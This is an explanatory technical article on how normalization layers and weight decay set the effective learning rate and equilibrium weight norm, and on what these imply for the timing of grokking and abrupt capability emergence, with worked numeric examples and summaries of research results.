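# How normalization and scale invariance affect when behavior changes during training

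## Scale invariance, effective learning rate and three meanings of timing

Normalization layers, a standard component of neural networks, rescale the signals inside the network to a fixed size. As a side effect, the network's output depends on the direction of many of the weights but hardly at all on their overall size. Because of this property, called scale invariance, the size of those weights mainly affects how fast the network changes during training. Networks sometimes acquire an ability abruptly, after thousands of training steps with no visible sign of it. Researchers have begun to ask whether controlling the size of the weights gives any control over when such a change happens, how abrupt it is, and how predictable it is.

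### One normalized neuron

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to the next layer. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. Training consists of many steps, each of which computes the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a short distance downhill. Each step changes the weights w to w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the learning rate.

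A neuron with incoming weights w = (1, 2) receives a batch of three examples, (0, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2), so its weighted sums are 2, 4 and 6. BatchNorm, a normalization layer introduced in 2015, subtracts the batch average (4) and divides by the standard deviation (about 1.63), which gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling both weights changes the sums to 4, 8 and 12, the average to 8 and the standard deviation to about 3.27. The normalized values stay the same, so everything after this layer receives the same numbers as before. *AdamP* (2020), a paper on optimizers, states this property as Norm(wᵀx) = Norm((cw)ᵀx) for any positive c.

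Which weights have to grow together to leave the output unchanged depends on the type of normalization. BatchNorm computes the average and standard deviation separately for each neuron, so doubling one neuron's weights leaves the output unchanged. LayerNorm computes them across all the neurons in a layer for a single example, so doubling one neuron's weights changes its value relative to the others, and the output changes. The output stays the same only if the layer's whole weight matrix doubles. RMSNorm, which is common in language models, is LayerNorm without subtracting the average.

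The general property is L(cw) = L(w) for every c > 0. Nearly all the theory depends on two facts that follow from it.

When w is fixed and c varies, L(cw) stays constant, so its derivative with respect to c is zero. At c = 1, the chain rule gives that derivative as ∇L(w)·w, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating both sides of L(cw) = L(w) with respect to w, with c fixed, gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), or ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c. Doubling the weights therefore halves the gradient.

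*Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2022) uses the function f(x, y) = x²/(x² + y²), which makes two properties of scale-invariant functions easy to check. At (1, 1), its value is 1/2 and its gradient is (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to (1, 1). At (2, 2), the value is still 1/2, but the gradient is (0.25, −0.25), half as long. The function is constant along any ray from the origin. Farther out, the same change in value between two rays is spread over a longer arc, so the slope is gentler.

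### The effective learning rate

Since only direction matters, the useful measure of speed is how fast the direction turns. Write w as r·u, where r is the weight norm ‖w‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and u is a vector of length 1. Call the gradient at u simply g; the gradient at w is then g/r. A step of gradient descent produces r·u − (η/r)g, and dividing by r gives

u − (η/r²)g.

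The direction therefore moves exactly as it would if the weights had norm 1 and the learning rate were η/‖w‖², which is called the effective learning rate. One factor of ‖w‖ comes from the gradient, which is smaller when the weights are larger. The other comes from geometry, because a step of a given length turns a long vector through a smaller angle than a short one. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) concludes that multiplying the initial weights by C has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by C². Weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fraction at every step, slightly changes the effective learning rate. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (Amin, Chang and Khanna, 2026) derives the exact step size as η/(a‖w‖²), where a = 1 − ηλ and λ is the decay strength. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the difference is one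 part in 20,000.

Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides the gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. This cancels the factor of 1/‖w‖ from the smaller gradient but leaves the geometric factor, so the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖. In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, van Laarhoven (2017) derived both formulas and concluded that Adam only partly removes the dependence on the norm.

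Suppose the norm of some weights doubles from 10 to 20 while the learning rate η stays fixed. Under gradient descent with η = 0.1, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter of its value, from 0.001 to 0.00025. Under Adam with η = 0.001, it falls by half, from 0.0001 to 0.00005.

Effective training time is the sum of the effective learning rates over all steps so far. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict loss curves. If an ability appeared only after a fixed amount of effective training time, the weight norm would affect when it appeared. For example, if a run at norm 10 needed 10,000 steps, the same run at norm 20 would need 40,000 steps under gradient descent and 20,000 under Adam. Researchers disagree about whether abilities do appear after a fixed amount of effective training time.

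The effective learning rate is also a slightly indirect measure of speed, because the angle the weights turn in each update (the angular step) depends on the size of g too. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) therefore measures speed by the average angle between successive weight vectors.

A step perpendicular to the weights always increases their norm, by Pythagoras, while weight decay reduces it, and in many runs the two effects balance at an equilibrium norm. When weights are scale-invariant, weight decay raises their effective learning rate. Van Laarhoven pointed out that it cannot serve its original purpose of keeping networks simple and preventing overfitting, because shrinking these weights does not change the function the network computes.

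Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately and averages over past steps, so its update need not be perpendicular to the weights even where the gradient is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tuning a language model by its effective learning rate and long-run weight norm, notes this and treats the part of the update parallel to the weights as roughly zero.

### Where transformers break the symmetry

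It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. In a ResNet, an image network, normalization directly follows every layer except the last, so nearly all the weights are scale-invariant. Language models use transformers, which carry one vector per token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to that vector. A block usually normalizes its input but not the output it adds.

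*Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (2026) examines a GPT-style model whose cleanly scale-invariant weights are the query and key matrices, which set how strongly each token draws on the others. These matrices are scale-invariant because the model normalizes queries and keys right after computing them, which not all transformers do. Other matrices are only approximately invariant, and the paper finds that the loss is highly sensitive to the learning rate of the feed-forward block's input layer.

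Liu and colleagues go through the exceptions in detail:

- Doubling a block's weights makes its contribution larger relative to the vector it joins. In attention, the value and output matrices multiply each other, so doubling both makes that contribution four times as large.
- Feed-forward blocks often contain a gate whose response is not proportional to its input, and no single scale factor cancels a change there.
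- Token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first block, set the starting size of the running sum.
- The last layer produces the logits, the raw scores that the network converts to probabilities. Doubling a two-way score from (2, 0) to (4, 0) raises the favored answer from 88% to 98%, and the loss changes accordingly.
- Normalization layers have trainable gains, and the loss depends on their size too.

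*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) assumes exact scale invariance in its theory and calls this a "strong idealisation". The assumption may still be useful. Liu and colleagues trained language models with very different learning rates and weight norms but the same ratio η/‖w‖ at each step, and got nearly the same loss curves. The effective learning rate formula works better in transformers than scale invariance can explain.

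### Grokking and sudden emergence

The best-studied abrupt change is grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 problems in division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy improved very little until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

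The run behind this curve used no weight decay, although the same paper found weight decay very effective at improving generalization on such tasks. The climb looks steep because the time axis is logarithmic, but it took up roughly nine tenths of the run's steps.

Language models show a related pattern, but without the long stretch of perfect training accuracy beforehand. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training and ten runs per size, each starting from different random weights. In one test, the model had to predict the next item after a counting sequence had run once to 9 and then again to 8. The probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a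 run of 143,000. The jump came at different steps in different runs. Some of the smaller models never showed the jump, but all ten runs did at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters.

### Onset, transition width and spread

The timing of such a change can refer to three different quantities. Onset is the step at which the new behavior first passes a stated threshold. Transition width is the number of steps the behavior takes to go from nearly absent to nearly complete. Spread is how much the onset varies between runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and other random choices in a run.

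The figures below are invented. Onset here means 50% accuracy, width runs from 10% to 90%, and each row has three seeds.

| Case | Onset of the three runs (steps) | Average onset | Width of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9,000 / 10,000 / 11,000 | 10,000 | 400 |
| Earlier | 3,000 / 4,000 / 5,000 | 4,000 | 400 |
| More gradual | 9,000 / 10,000 / 11,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Easier to predict | 9,900 / 10,000 / 10,100 | 10,000 | 400 |

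Each row below the baseline changes only one of the three quantities when spread is measured in steps. As a share of the average onset, however, the spread is also larger in the "earlier" runs, at ±25% compared with ±10% in the baseline. The mean of the three baseline curves takes about 2,200 steps to climb from 10% to 90%, although each run takes only 400, so a smooth average curve is not evidence that individual runs change gradually.

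The measured onset of grokking depends on the accuracy threshold, and researchers have not agreed on one. On similar arithmetic tasks, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) uses 90% accuracy on unseen problems, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) uses 95%, and *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses 99%. When accuracy climbs slowly, as in Power and colleagues' curve, the choice of threshold could shift the measured onset a great deal.

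Papers report width far less often. In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy to measure the time of the jump and its sharpness separately. In both of their settings, a linear model and a small network, the jump was less sharp the longer generalization lagged behind the fit to the training data. So onset and width can change together even though they are distinct. A uniform slowdown would be enough to cause this. If every step accomplished a quarter as much, onset and width would both quadruple, and the shape of the change would be the same.

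Kataria measured how much the onset of grokking varies between seeds by rerunning ten configurations with five seeds each. The standard deviation was typically 8% of the mean onset, but it was 18% for a configuration close to not grokking at all. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports nine runs with a mean onset of 3,398 steps and a standard deviation of 361, or about 11%. When a configuration is close to not grokking, variation between seeds can be mistaken for the effect of another change. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of a network with about 12,000 parameters, changing the number of processor threads seemed to cut the share of runs that grokked from 95% to 55%. The effect disappeared in comparisons that paired runs by seed.

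Of Kataria's 356 completed runs, 59 had not generalized within the 150,000-step limit, so they have no onset to report. An average onset over the rest leaves out the slowest cases.

### What sets the date

The questions are what determines when a new behavior appears, and whether controlling the weight norm makes the change earlier, more gradual or easier to predict. There are three competing views on the first question.

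On the weight-norm view, the network generalizes only after weight decay brings the norm down from the high value that goes with memorizing. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) times the logarithm of the ratio of the squared norms before and after this decrease. On the effective-learning-rate view, put forward by Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, the timing depends on whether the weights move fast enough relative to their size for the network to rebuild its internal representations. On the task-and-data view, the timing depends mostly on how hard the pattern is to find and how much of it appears in the training data. In Kataria's fit, doubling the share of the table used for training cuts the onset time to about a quarter of its previous value.

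These views are hard to tell apart. More weight decay lowers the norm, which raises the effective learning rate, so a finding that weight decay hastens grokking is consistent with both of the first two views. Normalization should help separate them. If weights are exactly scale-invariant, their norm doesn't affect what the network computes and can change when grokking happens only through the effective learning rate. Without normalization, a smaller norm also means smaller logits, which directly affect the loss. The task-and-data view is compatible with the other two, since Kataria's formula includes the learning rate and weight decay as well as the amount of data.

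## How the direction and size of normalized weights evolve

The effective learning rate drifts during an ordinary training run even when the learning rate η is constant, because gradient steps and weight decay keep changing the weight norm.

### Growth, shrinkage and balance

From here on, g stands for the length of the gradient at norm 1, so the gradient at norm ‖w‖ has length g/‖w‖. Because the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, each gradient step adds its own squared length to the squared norm. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. One step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which computes each gradient on a small random batch of the data) therefore changes the squared norm from ‖w‖² to

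(1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²g²/‖w‖².

Without weight decay the norm can only grow, though more and more slowly. If g stays constant, the norm grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of steps, and the effective learning rate falls as one over the square root of that number. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) measured the effective learning rate in the first layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small labeled images. It fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data) without weight decay, but with weight decay it stayed roughly constant between scheduled cuts in the learning rate. Van Laarhoven noted that the slowdown without decay can depend a lot on the first steps of a run, which makes results harder to reproduce.

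Weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² from the squared norm at each step. Growth and shrinkage balance when this equals η²g²/‖w‖², which gives the equilibrium norm:

‖w‖⁴ ≈ ηg²/(2λ).

A step of length ηg/‖w‖ turns a vector of length ‖w‖ by about ηg/‖w‖² radians. At the equilibrium norm, g cancels and the angular step is

√(2ηλ).

So if the gradients become larger, the norm rises until each step again turns the weights by the same angle as before.

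With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and g = 1, the equilibrium norm is about 3.16. At that norm, each gradient step adds 0.001 to the squared norm of 10, and weight decay removes the same amount. Each step turns the weights by 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree. The turn would be 0.1 radians at norm 1, where growth is 100 times decay, and 0.001 radians at norm 10, where decay is 100 times growth.

Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, showed that the fourth power of the norm approaches its equilibrium value exponentially, at a rate of 4ηλ per step. In the example, the gap shrinks to 37% of its size every 5,000 steps, and only about 2% remains after 1/(ηλ) = 20,000 steps, which is about 51 epochs with 50,000 training images in batches of 128. The time needed depends only logarithmically on the starting norm. A run that starts at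 norm 1 comes within 3% of the equilibrium norm after roughly 11,000 steps, and one that starts at norm 10 needs about 34,000.

Van Laarhoven derived the balance in 2017 by assuming that training had converged. (The paper gives the effective learning rate as √(η/λ), but its formula for the norm implies √(ηλ).) In *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) objected that weights which keep turning by a constant angle have not converged. They proved that the norm settles anyway, provided that ηλ is small, the average of g² holds steady for a while, and g² never falls too far below that average. They also trained a ResNet-50 on the ImageNet image dataset with η = 0.2 and λ = 0.0001. The formula predicts an angular step of 0.0063 radians for these values, and the layer they tracked settled at that step while training was still under way.

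The weights can reach the same equilibrium without the loss falling. Kosson and colleagues derived it for a random walk, in which the gradients are pure noise and the network learns nothing.

Weight decay on scale-invariant weights is interchangeable with a learning rate schedule. Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, proved that a run with weight decay passes through the same sequence of networks as a run without it whose learning rate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλ)² at each step. In the example, the learning rate would grow by 0.01% per step, or about sevenfold every 20,000 steps. They tested such a schedule on a ResNet trained with momentum, multiplying the learning rate by 1.481 every epoch. The weights grew exponentially, but normalization kept the network well behaved.

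### What a cut in the learning rate does

Many training schedules cut the learning rate tenfold at set points. The norm doesn't change immediately, so the effective learning rate and the angular step both drop tenfold at first. The new equilibrium norm is lower by a factor of ⁴√10, or about 1.78. As weight decay slowly shrinks the norm to this value, the angular step rises until it is smaller than before the cut by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2. The settling time is inversely proportional to η, so it is now ten times as long. In the example, with g still equal to 1, the formula gives the following values over time.

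| Steps after the cut from η = 0.1 to 0.01 | Weight norm | Angular step (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 3.16 | 0.0100 |
| 0 | 3.16 | 0.0010 |
| 50,000 | 2.56 | 0.0015 |
| 100,000 | 2.17 | 0.0021 |
| 200,000 | 1.85 | 0.0029 |
| Eventually | 1.78 | 0.0032 |

Li and colleagues use the recovery of the effective learning rate to explain a familiar pattern in image training, in which the error falls sharply after a learning-rate cut and then slowly rises again. The network first settles into a nearby low point of the loss, and as the effective rate recovers, larger steps move it out. Practitioners usually stop training soon after the last cut, before the error can rise again.

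In a standard ImageNet schedule, Wan and colleagues found that the angular step reached its new value within 15 epochs of the first learning-rate cut. After the second cut, this would have taken about ten times as long, but the third cut came 20 epochs later. When they divided the weights by ⁴√10 at each cut, the angular step went to its predicted value immediately, which is good evidence that the lag comes from the weight norm's slow adjustment.

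The same lag also occurs with smooth schedules. Kosson and colleagues observed weights falling out of equilibrium late in training because weight decay couldn't shrink them as fast as the equilibrium norm fell.

Growth in the weight norm also complicates comparisons with methods that hold the norm fixed. *HyperTransfer* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with fixed-norm training, using learning rate schedules that both ended at a tenth of their peak. The effective learning rate also ended at a tenth of its peak when the norm was fixed, but at 0.047 of its peak on average when the norm was free, because the weights had grown. In a language model modified to be strictly scale-invariant, Yuan and colleagues then matched the effective learning rates step by step, along with the optimizer's running averages, and the two kinds of training gave nearly identical loss curves.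 In such a network, a suitable learning rate schedule can reproduce any effect that fixing the norm has on learning.

### Momentum, AdamW and Muon

Few large models train with plain SGD. With momentum, each update includes a fraction β, usually 0.9, of the previous update. AdamW is a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty on their size to the loss. Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole weight matrices. It takes the running average of the gradient and sets all its singular values (the amounts by which a matrix stretches different directions) to 1.

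Kosson and colleagues derived the equilibrium for several optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) refined the result for AdamW and extended it to Muon. In the table, C is the number of weights, and the formulas assume that ηλ is small.

| Optimizer | Equilibrium norm | Angular step |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (ηg²/2λ)^¼ | √(2ηλ) |
| SGD with momentum | (ηg²/(2λ(1 − β)))^¼ | √(2ηλ/(1 + β)) |
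| AdamW | √(ηC/2λ) | √(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)) |
| Muon | roughly proportional to √(η/λ) | no closed formula |

Momentum of 0.9 makes SGD settle about ten times faster, in around 2,000 steps in the example. In AdamW, the same β cuts the angular step to 23% of √(2ηλ). The smaller step doesn't make the weights travel less far in the long run, because successive updates point in similar directions and add up. This also offsets the effect of shorter updates on AdamW's equilibrium norm, which therefore doesn't depend on β. Wen and colleagues give the exact angular step for AdamW as √(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + (1 − ηλ)β)), which differs from the table's entry by about 0.01% at typical settings.

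Muon's angular step depends on how similar its successive updates are, which Wen and colleagues estimated by simulation. They also proved that Muon's successive updates are never more similar than AdamW's at the same β, so Muon turns the weights by at least as large an angle per step as AdamW does for the same η, λ and β.

These derivations assume that gradients are random noise of equal strength in every direction, which isn't true of any useful training run. The predictions still worked well for language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues trained one model with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and another with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. Because ηλ is the same in both runs, the theory predicts equal angular steps and a norm twice as large in the second run. The loss curves nearly coincided, and the norms of the query and key matrices in the layer they examined were roughly twice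 as large in the second run.

Weights that are not scale-invariant have a gradient with a component along the weights themselves. Kosson and colleagues showed that this component acts like extra weight decay, which can be positive or negative. In a GPT-2 model without any added normalization of the weights, the angular step was still often close to the one predicted for scale-invariant weights.

Some runs never reach equilibrium. Kosson and colleagues built versions of common optimizers that hold the norm and turn the weights at the predicted equilibrium speed from the first step. On a GPT-2 model, this gave the same loss as AdamW, 3.18. On a small German-to-English translation model, the translation score fell from 34.6 to 20.0. The original run had so little weight decay that it finished long before equilibrium, so the equilibrium speed was far too slow for it. After the researchers retuned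 the weight decay setting, which determines that speed, the score rose to 34.7. Anyone who holds the norm to control timing could also set the wrong speed in this way.

The theory also gives each layer its own rate of rotation. With the older form of Adam, the equilibrium angular step depends on the size of the gradient, and Kosson and colleagues saw it vary about thirtyfold between layers in one image network. With AdamW, the layers turned at similar speeds. A single effective learning rate therefore summarizes the whole network better with AdamW than with the older form of Adam.

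### Three regimes at a held norm

When the weight norm is free to change, it is hard to separate the effect of a given effective learning rate from the effect of changes in that rate. Kodryan and colleagues therefore held the total norm of all scale-invariant weights constant by rescaling them after every step, which confines the weights to a sphere. With a constant learning rate, the overall effective learning rate is then constant too. They found three regimes: convergence at low rates, a chaotic equilibrium at medium rates, and divergence at high rates.

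Their toy model shows where the first boundary comes from. It is the sum of three copies of the function x²/(x² + y²), multiplied by 1, 2 and 4. Each copy has its own pair of weights, and the norm of all six weights together stays at 1.

One copy with coefficient a converges to its minimum of zero if its effective learning rate is below 1/a. Above that, each step overshoots, and the value hovers above zero. A pair of weights with norm r has effective learning rate η/r², so it converges only if r² is greater than ηa. The three squared norms add up to 1, so all three pairs can converge only if η × (1 + 2 + 4) is less than 1. The threshold is therefore η = 1/7, or about 0.143.

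Kodryan and colleagues ran the model at three learning rates:

- At 0.1, the pairs need squared norms of at least 0.7 in total, which fits within 1. The function fell quickly to zero.
- At 0.2 they need 1.4, so at least one pair always overshoots. The function stabilized at a positive level, which the theory puts at about 1. A random point would average 3.5.
- At 0.5 the function jumped about chaotically.

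Although the total norm is constant, its distribution among the pairs can change. A pair that turns faster than the others gains norm while the others lose it, and this slows its turning. In the chaotic equilibrium, this continues until all pairs have about the same angular step. In the convergent regime, the gradients usually vanish before the angular steps equalize.

The same regimes appeared in real image networks. Kodryan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs, at effective learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 5. They froze the last layer and the trainable parts of the normalization layers to make the networks fully scale-invariant. At low rates the training loss fell steadily toward zero, and the higher of these rates gave flatter minima and lower test error. At medium rates, such as 0.001 for the small network, the loss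 stopped falling at a level that was higher for higher rates. At the highest rates the networks did no better than guessing.

In the chaotic equilibrium, changing the effective learning rate moved the loss to the level associated with the new rate. In the convergent regime, lowering the rate left the network on the same path, but raising it enough made the network leave that path and settle in a flatter minimum.

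Near the boundary between the first two regimes, some runs stayed at a constant loss for a long time and then suddenly began to converge. These runs show that training can change abruptly while the total norm and the overall effective learning rate stay fixed. Kodryan and colleagues conjecture that the path to low loss passes through a very steep region of the loss, and that only small enough steps can get through it.

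### Periodic destabilization

The equilibrium formula assumes that g is roughly constant. Once a network fits all its training data, g can become very small, which lowers the equilibrium norm. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights and the small gradients do little to offset this, so the effective learning rate rises.

Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training*, showed that normalization and weight decay together can produce a repeating cycle. At first the loss is high, and large gradients make the norm grow, which lowers the effective learning rate. Once the network reaches nearly zero training error, its gradients become small and weight decay shrinks the norm. This raises the effective learning rate until a few large steps push the network out of the low-loss region. The loss and gradients then rise sharply, the norm grows quickly,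 the effective learning rate drops, and the cycle repeats.

In one run of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the loss destabilized around epoch 200. If the gradients are negligible, weight decay alone doubles the effective learning rate about every 89 epochs at these settings. A larger ηλ shortens this doubling time, and the cycles were indeed shorter at higher learning rates and stronger weight decay.

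Lobacheva and colleagues also reconciled the cycle with the idea of equilibrium by proving that the squared norm eventually stays between the smallest and largest values of g, each multiplied by √(η/2λ). This range is narrow when g hardly varies, so the norm looks constant, but it is wide enough for the norm to swing back and forth if g collapses whenever the network fits its data.

Each cycle led to a different solution. On CIFAR-10, the predictions of networks from well-separated cycles soon differed about as much as those of two networks trained from scratch. The early destabilizations also lowered the test error, which ended below that of runs with a fixed effective learning rate. A sudden change in a network's behavior can therefore come from the optimizer's dynamics, even when the network has gained no new ability.

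To test the mechanism, Lobacheva and colleagues held the norm constant, and the cycles disappeared. When they fixed the norm from the start, runs with a low effective learning rate converged, and runs with a high one got stuck at a high loss. For the run that had destabilized at epoch 200, fixing the norm at epoch 150 prevented the destabilization. Fixing it at epoch 180 was slightly too late to prevent one rise in the loss, but the network recovered and never destabilized again.

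The cycle occurs only if the effective learning rate rises while the loss is low, which cannot happen when the norm of the weights is fixed. The chaotic equilibrium can still occur with a fixed norm, because it arises when the steps are too large for the network to settle into a minimum, even at a constant effective learning rate. If the norm is fixed at a value that makes the steps too large, the network stays in this state, whereas weight decay would at least let the norm adjust.

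Most practitioners never see the cycles. Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, delays fitting, sometimes beyond the end of training. Typical runs are also much shorter than 1,000 epochs and gradually lower the learning rate. Grokking experiments, however, often train small networks with constant weight decay long after the networks have fitted their data, and these conditions are similar to those in which the cycles occur.

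### From the dynamics to a date

Suppose that a behavior appears after a fixed amount of effective training time. The initial norm would then affect the step at which it appears, and we can calculate by how much from the equations. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and g = 1, a run that starts at the equilibrium norm of 3.16 accumulates 0.01 of effective time per step and reaches a total of 200 after 20,000 steps. A run that starts at norm 1 reaches 200 after about 14,000 steps, and one that starts at norm 10 reaches it after about 37,000.

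The differences stop growing for behaviors that appear later, because the weights change direction at the same speed in all three runs once they have all reached equilibrium. From then on, the run that started at norm 10 stays about 17,000 steps behind the one that started at equilibrium. Without weight decay, there is no equilibrium to limit the delay.

Weight decay also reduces the contribution of any earlier weights to 37% of its size after 1/(ηλ) steps, regardless of the gradients. The norm, the effective learning rate and the contribution of earlier weights therefore all change over the same timescale. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports a grokking delay proportional to 1/(ηλ). We would expect that scaling if any of the three determined when grokking happens, so it isn't strong evidence for the weight-norm view in particular.

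Li and colleagues conjectured that the network's behavior also settles after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). From then on, the probability of each possible output on a given input should stop changing, even though the weights keep moving. They trained a small network on handwritten digits 500 times under each of three schedules that ended with the same ηλ. Once ηλ was equal, the average training and test errors were nearly the same. On CIFAR-10, they disturbed the effective learning rate of settled networks and found that the recovery time was almost proportional to 1/(ηλ).

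If the conjecture held for grokking tasks, a network would have to generalize within some modest multiple of 1/(ηλ) steps or never do so. A network that grokked much later, at constant settings, would refute the conjecture for that task. Power and colleagues' run is not a counterexample because it used no weight decay, so the conjecture set no limit on when it could generalize. Li and colleagues tested only image classifiers, which learn most of what they will learn early in training.

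AdamW's equilibrium norm and angular step depend only on the optimizer's settings and the number of weights, so they are the same for a network learning to divide modulo 97 as for one trained on random noise. Predicting when a behavior will appear also requires knowing how far and in which direction the weights must turn, which the angular step doesn't determine. At 0.01 radians per step, weights that always turned the same way would cover a right angle in 157 steps, while weights on a random walk would need thousands of steps to get one radian from where they started.

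## The view that the weight norm sets the date

On the weight-norm view, a network must move from a solution with large weights to one with small weights before it generalizes, and weight decay determines how fast it moves. The two norms and the strength of the decay would then be enough to estimate when the network will generalize.

### Fitting first, shrinking later

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argued in *Omnigrok* (2022) that generalizing solutions have a moderate weight norm. A network that starts with large weights first fits its training data at a high norm, where it generalizes badly. Weight decay of strength λ then lowers the norm over a time proportional to 1/λ. They produced grokking in image classification and sentiment analysis by using large initial weights, small datasets and weight decay.

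Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, considered this explanation appealing but informal, and proved a version of it. They studied gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The weights w move with velocity −∇F(w) − λw, where F is the training loss and λ is the strength of weight decay. If λ is very small, the weights at first follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay, until they reach a solution that fits the data. Large networks have a continuous set of such solutions. ∇F is zero on this set, so only weight decay moves the weights there. Whenever it pulls them off the set, the loss gradient pushes them back. The weights therefore slide along the set toward smaller norm, at a speed proportional to λ, so the slide takes a time of order 1/λ.

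A model with two weights can show both phases. Suppose the single training example requires w₁ + w₂ = 2 and the weights start at (3, 1). The loss gradient quickly lowers both weights by the same amount, to (2, 0), which fits the example. Weight decay then moves them along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 toward (1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm, and the difference between the two weights shrinks as e^(−λt). If the true rule is (1, 1), the correct output on a test example that depends only on w₁ is 1. With λ = 0.001, the model's output is 2 after the fast phase and 1.5 at time 693, while the training loss stays close to zero.

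The test error in this example falls smoothly. The proof gives a timescale for the improvement, but it doesn't explain a jump.

Boursier and colleagues also trained a model to fill in a 20-by-20 table of numbers, generated from three underlying patterns, using half of its entries. With λ = 0.001, the model fitted the known entries by about time 1, but it used many more than three patterns. All but three began to fade at about time 100, and the model had recovered the true table by about time 10,000. In this problem a smaller norm means fewer patterns, so the predictions improve as the norm falls.

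The theorem concerns only the weights and doesn't guarantee that a solution with a smaller norm predicts better. It also excludes classification tasks in which the network can separate the training data perfectly, because without weight decay the weights would then grow forever. The usual grokking experiments on modular arithmetic, which are the main evidence for the weight-norm view, use tasks of this kind, so the theorem supports that view only by analogy.

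### The norm-separation delay law

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* applies similar reasoning to modular arithmetic and to training in discrete steps. It comes from a group around Truong Xuan Khanh in Hanoi. Write θ_mem for the weights when the network has just fitted its training data, and θ_post for the weights after it has generalized. The delay between the two is then proportional to

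log(‖θ_mem‖²/‖θ_post‖²)/(ηλ).

Suppose that η = 0.001, λ = 1, and the norm has to halve before the network generalizes.

1. Once the network fits its data, the loss gradient is close to zero. Each step then only multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ = 0.999.
2. The squared norm therefore shrinks by a factor of about 0.998 per step, which is a contraction rate of 2ηλ = 0.002.
3. Halving the norm divides the squared norm by 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386.
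4. The delay is 1.386/0.002, or about 690 steps.

Doubling the weight decay would halve this delay. If the norm had to fall to a quarter instead of a half, the delay would only double, because each halving takes the same number of steps.

The law depends on several assumptions. The memorizing and generalizing solutions must both fit the training data, and the memorizing one must have the larger norm. The gradient must stay small after memorization, and the network must respond almost linearly to changes in its weights. The most important assumption is that the test loss stays high until the norm has fallen to its final level. The mathematics shows how long the norm takes to fall, but the claim that generalization does not happen before then needs experimental evidence.

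The group trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, with ten seeds for each value of λ. Onset is when a run reaches 99% accuracy on unseen problems.

| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalized | Mean onset (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | none |

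Between 0.1 and 1, stronger weight decay brought the onset forward about as much as the law predicts. At 2 and above, either weight decay kept the norm so low that there was hardly any gap left to close, or the network never memorized. The runs at 0.01 are less informative because they ended after 15,000 steps, and by the law's scaling they would have needed more than 100,000.

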